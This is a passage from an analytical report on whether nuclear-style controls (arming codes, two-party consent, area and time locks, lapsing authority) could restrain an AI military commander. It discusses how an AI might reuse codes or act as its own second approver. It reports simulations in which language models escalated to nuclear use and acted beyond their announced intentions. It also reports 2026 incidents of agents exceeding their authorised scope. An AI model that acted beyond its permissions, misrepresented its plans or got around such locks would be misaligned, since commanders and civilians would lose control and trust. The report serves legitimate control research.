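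But the doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It says that AI raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. Commanders remain responsible for what their forces attack and for obeying the law of war, whatever tools they use. An appendix on the history of automated targeting says that automation cannot replace human thinking.

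Forecasting a weapon also does not authorise it. Armed forces write about many technologies they never field, and the directive still applies to any autonomous weapon the chapter might inspire. But the revision does show that American planners can describe removing humans from conventional targeting decisions as a likely military need. A nuclear doctrine that made the same forecast about launch would contradict the 2022 policy.

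In September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Pentagon set it up in October. Despite its name, people run the command. The Senate committee had proposed a similar command to train forces, write doctrine and oversee the use of robotic systems.

Sagan's account of nuclear organisations gives a reason to watch the new command. Once an organisation's budget and its officers' careers depend on autonomous weapons, those officers have an interest in using more of them. They may also gain the expertise to recognise bad ones, which Patriot's operators and their superiors often lacked in 2003. It is too early to know which effect will be stronger.

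### A supplier that asked for limits

In the early 1960s, the pressure to put locks on nuclear weapons came from outside the armed forces. The closest equivalent in 2026 came from Anthropic, a contractor that supplies AI models to the Pentagon's classified networks and whose models were used in operations against Iran. In February, the company had a dispute with the Pentagon over contract terms. It held that the technology was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

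Anthropic asked for more than the directive requires, since the directive allows a weapon to select and attack targets after a human has deployed it. The Pentagon's best reply is that a private company should not decide how an elected government fights its wars. A supplier's limits also bind only that supplier, and a government that dislikes them can buy from someone else. But three days after the June memorandum on autonomous weapons policy became the administration's position, Coons and Reed introduced their bill, and Bloomberg Law traced the proposed ban to Anthropic's concerns in its headline. If that is right, the company had some of the influence that Holifield's inspectors had in 1961, though the result so far is much weaker.

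Unlike the nuclear prohibition, this objection is qualified by "not yet". If unreliability is the problem, better software would remove it. The Coons-Reed bill is similarly conditional. It would require human oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold", according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026). None of the nuclear rules described here would expire under such a condition.

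Senator Slotkin's *AI GUARDRAILS ACT 1 PAGER* (2026) justifies an unconditional rule by arguing that some command decisions are so risky and consequential that they should remain human "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making." Nuclear launch is one of them because of its potential for mass destruction. Legislators could extend that argument to an AI system directing a whole army if they came to believe that one fault in it might do comparable harm.

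### What Trump and Xi agreed about "major military actions"

The strongest sign of the nuclear prohibition spreading came after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*).

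On its face this goes well beyond the Biden-Xi statement, because it covers conventional war. But Bessent also said that no major military operation "should be launched without a human being involved". A president who ordered an army to defend the river would satisfy that wording, even if an AI commander then chose every target for a week.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. China's account is more guarded than Bessent's. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. The ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems.

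The table sets the main American and US-Chinese texts side by side.

| Text | Nuclear weapons | Conventional force | Standing in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon policy | Human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decision (2022 review) | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" (Directive 3000.09) | Policy that an administration can rewrite |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | "Human control over the decision" | "Prudent and responsible" development of military AI | Political statement |
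| Senate committee draft, 2026 | No AI decision to launch or detonate | Human judgment, supervision and means of intervention | Congress still negotiating |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, as Bessent described it | No separate rule reported | Human involvement, and no autonomy for "major military actions" | No published terms |

### Two more years of talks in Geneva

While Bessent was describing this agreement, diplomats in Geneva were failing to agree on binding rules for autonomous weapons. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member countries decide by consensus. Seven members (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement, and the Red Cross asked for binding rules within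 a year.

The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise under which governments will "elaborate" an instrument and a group of experts will report back in 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that governments made no commitment to binding rules. The word "elaborate" was chosen deliberately; the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference said that some countries had rejected "negotiate", according to Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*, a newsletter that collects press reports.

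The United States had wanted five more years of work towards voluntary guidelines. Two European diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. Accounts of France and Germany conflict. The newsletter cites one report that lists them among the countries seeking a timetable for binding rules and another that lists them among the opponents. Stanciuc offers a possible explanation, reporting that France wanted a document with both binding and voluntary parts and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol.

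Russia obstructed the talks the most. It objected to the agenda on the first day, kept out observers including the European Union, and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates continued informally. In written submissions to earlier meetings, Russia had argued that existing humanitarian law was sufficient and that each state should decide what form human control takes. By that standard, a state could call almost any arrangement human control, including an AI commander that a general had switched on and left running.

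China has said for years that it favours restrictions, but it defines the forbidden weapons very narrowly. Its working papers for the convention, in 2018 and 2022, describe an unacceptable autonomous weapon as lethal, free of human control throughout its task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want a weapon with all these features. If the definition requires all five, it excludes any weapon that can be reliably switched off.

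The conference arguably brought a treaty closer, since governments now have a deadline and an instrument to draft. The instrument might be useful even if it is not binding, as the Biden-Xi statement may have been. But its subject is weapons that select and attack people by themselves, so it could exclude an AI commander that ordered human crews to fire, unless the drafters also regulate the decision to attack.

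## Could nuclear-style controls work when the commander is an AI system?

Nuclear-style controls could restrain an AI commander if engineers built them outside its software, because a negative control should not depend on the system following instructions. A lock on a drone's warhead, for example, works even if the system misreads an order to stay west of a highway. Engineers could build codes, two-party consent, limits on area and time, and expiring authority this way, but some of these would hamper the force much more than others when communications are jammed or the battle moves fast.

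*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detailed design for turning orders and rules of engagement into machine-readable clauses. Separate software, or a dedicated chip in a drone, would check each action against the clauses before the AI system could carry it out. The paper's military example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and it leaves lethal weapons to later work.

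### A code before weapons release

The conventional version of a permissive action link (PAL) would be a lock on each drone's arming circuit that opened only when a human headquarters sent the code. It would stop an AI commander from starting an attack that no human had ordered, and it would keep an enemy from arming a captured drone. But it would not control what the drones did after release, and they might fight all night, whereas a nuclear weapon explodes once.

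The delay that codes cause in a fast fight depends on how much each one unlocks. If an officer needs 30 seconds to check a target and send a code, 20 attacks an hour require ten minutes of work, but 200 require 100 minutes, more than one officer can do in an hour. A single code for the whole mission, sent before launch, adds almost no delay and still works if communications are later jammed, but it leaves every later choice of target to the software.

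The AI commander would probably relay messages to its drones, so it might be able to copy a code and reuse it. Each code should therefore work only once, for one weapon and one mission, and only the lock should be able to read it. Giving the codes to a second copy of the AI would defeat their purpose, which is to show that a human decided.

### Consent by two parties

Blycha and colleagues suggest a digital control similar to the two-person rule for selected kinds of attack. Each designated officer has separate software that contributes part of a key, and the attack can proceed only when enough parts are combined. One hacked computer or rogue officer therefore can't authorise force alone.

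Jamming makes it harder to get approval from two officers. If each has a 90% chance of being reachable, both are reachable only 81% of the time. If any two of three officers can approve, the chance rises to about 97%. Both figures assume that jamming affects each officer independently, so the officers would need different radio links and preferably different locations. Two officers also take at least as long to respond as one, so the arrangement suits a strike on a bunker on a restricted list but not defense against an incoming missile.

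An army short of officers might ask two copies of one AI model to approve each other's attacks. Suppose each reviewer approves a bad attack with probability *p*, and the correlation between the two reviewers' errors is *r*. The chance that both approve it is *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 1%, two independent reviewers let through one bad attack in 10,000. A correlation of 0.1 raises that to about 11 in 10,000, and a correlation of 0.5 to about 50. At a correlation of 1, they let through 100 in 10,000, the same as one reviewer.

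Two copies that see the same data are likely to be near the bad end of that range. A second copy would still help if an enemy tampered with one computer. But the two-person rule relies on each person noticing when the other does something wrong, and a copy is unlikely to notice a mistake it would make itself. Different sensors would lower the correlation. So would a model from another developer, although developers train their models on much of the same text. Shared memory would raise the correlation. Richard and colleagues warn that a change in behaviour can spread through agents with a common memory and move the whole group at once, which testing one agent at a time would not reveal.

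### Limits of area and time

An AI commander at the river might order attacks beyond the highway or after 06:00. A lock that checks a drone's position and clock against permitted limits would stop them. Of the four devices, this one suits conventional war best because it needs no radio link and the check takes a fraction of a second. In the fictional exercise, the planners expect the rescue drone to lose contact in the mountains, so they load the limits onto its chip before launch. The chip blocks any manoeuvre outside those limits, whether or not the link is working.

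An enemy who learns where the boundary is can put his guns just beyond it. He can also broadcast false satellite signals, so that a drone east of the highway calculates a position west of it. The drone therefore needs a second way to find its position, such as comparing the ground with a stored map, and the lock should treat a doubtful position as out of bounds. A second copy of the AI adds very little, because ordinary software can compare coordinates and two copies reading the same false signal would make the same mistake.

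If the AI commander sends targets to human gunners, the army could put the same check in the computer that receives the coordinates. The army should also tell the gunners the limits, since they can refuse an out-of-bounds order only if they can recognize it.

### Authority that lapses unless someone renews it

Authority that expires can stop a system even when a recall order fails to reach it. If headquarters must renew permission every ten minutes, a system that misses a recall can keep fighting for at most ten minutes. This protects against a missed ceasefire, a captured drone or a system that headquarters has lost track of.

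Eisenhower's predelegation gave commanders authority to use nuclear weapons when they lost contact with the president. An army that makes its drones' authority lapse when they lose contact is choosing the "never" side of the always/never dilemma instead, and it lets the enemy disable the drones by jamming them.

Renewal adds little burden in a fast fight because it need not interrupt any attack, but an officer who presses the same button every ten minutes may stop thinking about it. Letting a copy of the AI press the button would remove the human limit. Richard and colleagues would also have test results expire. A system that retains memories can behave differently a month later even if nobody has changed its software, so approval to field it should not last indefinitely.

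### Two hundred drones and a lost link

Suppose an AI commander runs on computers in an armoured vehicle near the river and directs 200 drones. It has permission to attack military vehicles between the two bridges until 06:00. From 02:00 to 04:00 it has no link to brigade headquarters, but it can still reach the drones. The figures that follow are invented.

If the orders have not changed, stopping lets the enemy cross, and the brigade loses 100 soldiers retaking the bank. But perhaps the two governments agreed a ceasefire that began at 02:30. If so, continuing at 20 attacks an hour for 90 minutes means 30 unauthorised attacks, which kill 300 people.

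The army could also write a narrower rule, letting the drones attack only vehicles that are crossing the water. This stops most of the assault, and the brigade loses 20 soldiers. Hardly anyone should be crossing during a ceasefire, so suppose the drones make one mistaken attack, which kills 10 people.

| Rule when the link fails | Deaths if orders are unchanged | Deaths if a ceasefire began at 02:30 |
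|---|---|---|
| Stop at once ("never") | 100 | 0 |
| Continue as before ("always") | 0 | 300 |
| Attack only vehicles crossing the water | 20 | 10 |

The table leaves out enemy soldiers the drones would kill with authorization. On these numbers, continuing causes fewer deaths than stopping if the chance of a ceasefire is below 25%. The narrow rule causes fewer deaths than either when that chance is between about 6% and 89%. If breaking the ceasefire would restart the war and kill another 5,000 people, continuing causes more deaths than stopping once the chance exceeds about 2%.

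The army can't estimate that chance from radio failures alone, because the enemy partly controls the link. An enemy who wanted to cross would jam it just beforehand, so a lost link may be a sign that the orders still stand. But if everyone knows that the drones continue when the link is lost, someone who wants to wreck a ceasefire only has to jam the radio.

A human captain who lost contact with his commanders would continue under mission command, using the purpose of his orders to decide what to do. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that commanders should treat advanced machines similarly, setting intent and limits without managing each action. They think some principles of mission command fit machines only in certain contexts. Losing contact is a difficult context. At 03:00 a captain might see enemy soldiers standing in the open with their headlights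 on and guess that something had changed. An army would need good evidence that its software could draw the same conclusion before letting it continue on intent alone.

### When to give permission back

The link might come back for only two seconds at 03:10 rather than return cleanly at 04:00. That would be long enough to receive a signal that all is well, but not the news of a ceasefire. In an article for the Modern War Institute, the researcher Burak Oktenli proposes the rule "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." He warns that software may treat recovery as failure in reverse and restore full permission as soon as one reading improves.

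Without such a rule, an enemy could use short bursts of interference to influence when the drones may fire. Intermittent jamming can be cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to locate. Permission to fire may also switch on and off when readings hover around a threshold. Engineers avoid a similar problem in thermostats by setting the heating to turn on at 18 degrees and off at 20.

Oktenli would have designers list the evidence a weapon needs for each kind of action, such as a reliable position fix or a confirmed target. If the weapon lost essential evidence, it would immediately lose permission for that action. To regain permission, it would need evidence that persisted over time, confirmation from an independent source, new approval from an operator, or some combination of these. The restored permission would apply only to the situation that justified it. If the target track or software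 version changed before the shot, the weapon would have to qualify again.

Suppose the link works for five seconds in every thirty. Software that restores permission as soon as the link returns would do so 120 times an hour, while software that waits for 60 unbroken seconds of contact would never restore it. But the enemy could then keep the drones restricted with one short jamming pulse a minute, which is much easier than jamming them continuously. Automatic recovery should therefore be slow, but a new, authenticated human order should restore permission at once. Such an order could be short enough to send in the five seconds when the link works.

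The order must be newly issued. If a renewal sent at 02:10 arrives at 03:10, the system should reject it as out of date. It should also check for a recall before acting on any other message. In Blycha and colleagues' design, the device stops as soon as it receives a recall and reports what it did while out of contact. Restoring one permission should not trigger an action that was waiting for it. In the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, making a launcher ready also fired it.

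Oktenli considers the objection that withdrawing permission rewards jamming by giving the enemy a sanctuary. He replies that keeping full authority does not defeat the jamming and only lets the weapon act on poor information. He would still let the weapon navigate, watch, follow a target or return home, and perhaps attack some kinds of target if several of its own sensors confirmed them. His reply is convincing when jamming has blinded the sensors, but less so when only the radio has failed, because the drone can still detect the bridge-layer as well as before and only cannot confirm that its orders still stand. An army should write separate rules for uncertainty about the target and uncertainty about the orders.

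Pentagon policy already covers part of this. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within its limits to stop or request operator input. Oktenli argues that testers should also plot what a weapon is permitted to do from moment to moment while they jam and deceive it. The plot would show whether the weapon's permissions narrow when they should and whether they are restored too soon.

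### Do human approvers catch mistakes?

Most of these devices depend on a human to grant, renew or restore permission, and that person may approve whatever the machine proposes. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested this with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

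Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They gave an answer, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all the rounds analysed, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

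Both groups seemed to under-trust the AI far more than they over-trusted it. The cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. But the measured rate of under-trust may be much too high. The paper describes an analysis of rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The analysis contains 516 cadet rounds, which is nearly all of the roughly 524 easier rounds in which cadets would have received AI advice (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, with advice in about four rounds out of nine). It therefore appears to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. A cadet who was right from the start and changed nothing would then count as rejecting correct advice.

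Under-trust can still kill. Kahn and colleagues cite the crew of the Vincennes, who by their account rejected a correct identification from Aegis.

The nine-country study suggests that a short introduction to AI might not correct over-trust. Over-trust followed a Dunning-Kruger pattern, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding. People in the full sample were also especially likely to change their answers when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. The cadets did the same, switching in 8.5% of rounds for a well-tested adviser and 4.6% for one still in testing. Whether the adviser was human made little difference to them. Relying on testing is sensible if the description is accurate. But if Richard and colleagues are right that test results go out of date, a sensible officer could trust a system because of tests that no longer describe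 it.

The cadets' better result may come from their training, but the experiment cannot establish that. The cadets all attended an American academy, while the public came from nine countries and had answered three years earlier. The cadets also got 77% correct in practice rounds, against 52% for the public, which is hardly better than guessing. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference. The experiment did not test how cadets would perform after two days without sleep or with several hundred targets to approve.

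Participants also gave their own answer before seeing the advice, an advantage that many approving officers lack. An army could copy this by asking officers to identify the target before showing them the AI's answer. This takes longer, so it would suit the few most dangerous attacks.

A high approval rate does not show whether the officer is paying attention. Richard and colleagues point out that approvals rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approving becomes a habit. They want armies to record how often operators reject proposals, and why. An army could go further and insert known bad targets into the queue, with the weapons disconnected from those proposals, as airport screeners are sometimes shown computer-generated images of weapons on their X-ray screens.

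### Language models in simulated crises

The best-known evidence on the judgement of language models in war comes from simulated crises. In 2024, a team led by Juan-Pablo Rivera found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. Another team, led by Max Lamparth, found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises both studies and uses newer models in longer games.

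Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention, then secretly chose an action that did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

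At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and strategic nuclear threats appeared in 76%. All-out attacks were rare. Gemini deliberately chose one. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, but according to the paper's main text, it had chosen a less extreme action each time and a rule that simulated accidents escalated it. Some of the paper's footnotes instead describe these attacks as GPT-5.2's own choice. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

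In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Expiring authority also sets a deadline, so an AI commander that is losing at 05:50 and whose authority ends at 06:00 might attempt something desperate in the last ten minutes. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from the rest of the scenario, and losing at the deadline was final in his games. Still, an army should test its AI commander near the end of its period of authority as well as in the middle.

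The games also give a reason not to rely on a model's own description of its plan. GPT-5.2 called a series of nuclear strikes "controlled" and "strictly limited". When Claude escalated beyond low-level moves, its actions went further than its announced intentions 60% to 70% of the time. Claude made those announcements to an opponent it was allowed to deceive, so they don't show that it would mislead its own commander. But an officer who has to approve an attack should see the coordinates and weapons, not just a summary.

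The 95% figure is a poor estimate of how a model would behave in a real war. The rules rewarded escalation, because whichever side had escalated further each turn gained territory, and enough territory won the game. There were only 21 games, and no humans played the same games for comparison. Payne gave the players Cold War-style leaders, one of them prone to dramatic gestures. He also says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and that newer models may behave differently.

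The simulation tests judgement but not obedience, because each model had authority to use every weapon it chose, including nuclear ones. An AI commander at the river would have no nuclear weapons and much narrower orders, so the games can't show how often it would exceed those orders. But they do suggest that a government should not expect a language model in that role to observe a nuclear taboo or to be generally reluctant to escalate.

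The games between copies of the same model are another reason for caution about using one model as its own second party. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and their game ended on the seventh, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The copies played as opponents rather than jointly approving an attack, and each pairing played only one game. But neither game showed any sign that a second copy corrects the first one's tendencies.

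### Would a machine obey the rules better than a soldier?

Some supporters of military AI argue that machines would break the rules of engagement less often than soldiers do. A machine doesn't get tired or frightened, or seek revenge for a dead friend. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could behave more lawfully in battle than people, partly because a robot doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself.

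Human error is a serious problem. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made as a Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks an AI system that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

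Ramos nevertheless opposes letting machines decide whom to kill in close ground combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean or at high altitude, where there is little to confuse them. In a city, a child crouching by a road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and he doubts that more data will teach software to tell the difference. His own case doesn't settle the argument, because human judgement failed there too. He broke no rule, but he was wrong about who was in front of him, and a perfectly obedient machine with the same reports might also have fired.

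A lock that compares coordinates will enforce a boundary more consistently than a tired soldier, but it can't identify civilians. Obedience can also be dangerous, because a machine that follows every properly authenticated order will shell a hospital when ordered to, which a soldier might refuse to do.

Current AI agents aren't reliably obedient either. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop such agents, and METR, an organisation that evaluates them, reported incidents in 2026 in which agents exceeded their authorised scope. Those agents were not commanding troops, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an AI commander would do the same, but they are reason enough not to assume that software will stay within its permissions.

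A fair comparison would give soldiers and AI systems the same rules and scenarios, and count the violations by each. Neither Payne's games nor the West Point experiment did this. Violations would also be hard to count because, as Richard and colleagues note, a system that changes its priorities after receiving new intelligence can look identical from outside to one that has misunderstood the commander's intent.

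The best evidence that machines enforce limits strictly therefore concerns simple locks, which an army could also use to constrain human commanders. A lock that blocked fire on the known positions of friendly troops might have stopped a mistaken order like the one in Afghanistan, if its data had included the Rangers' location.
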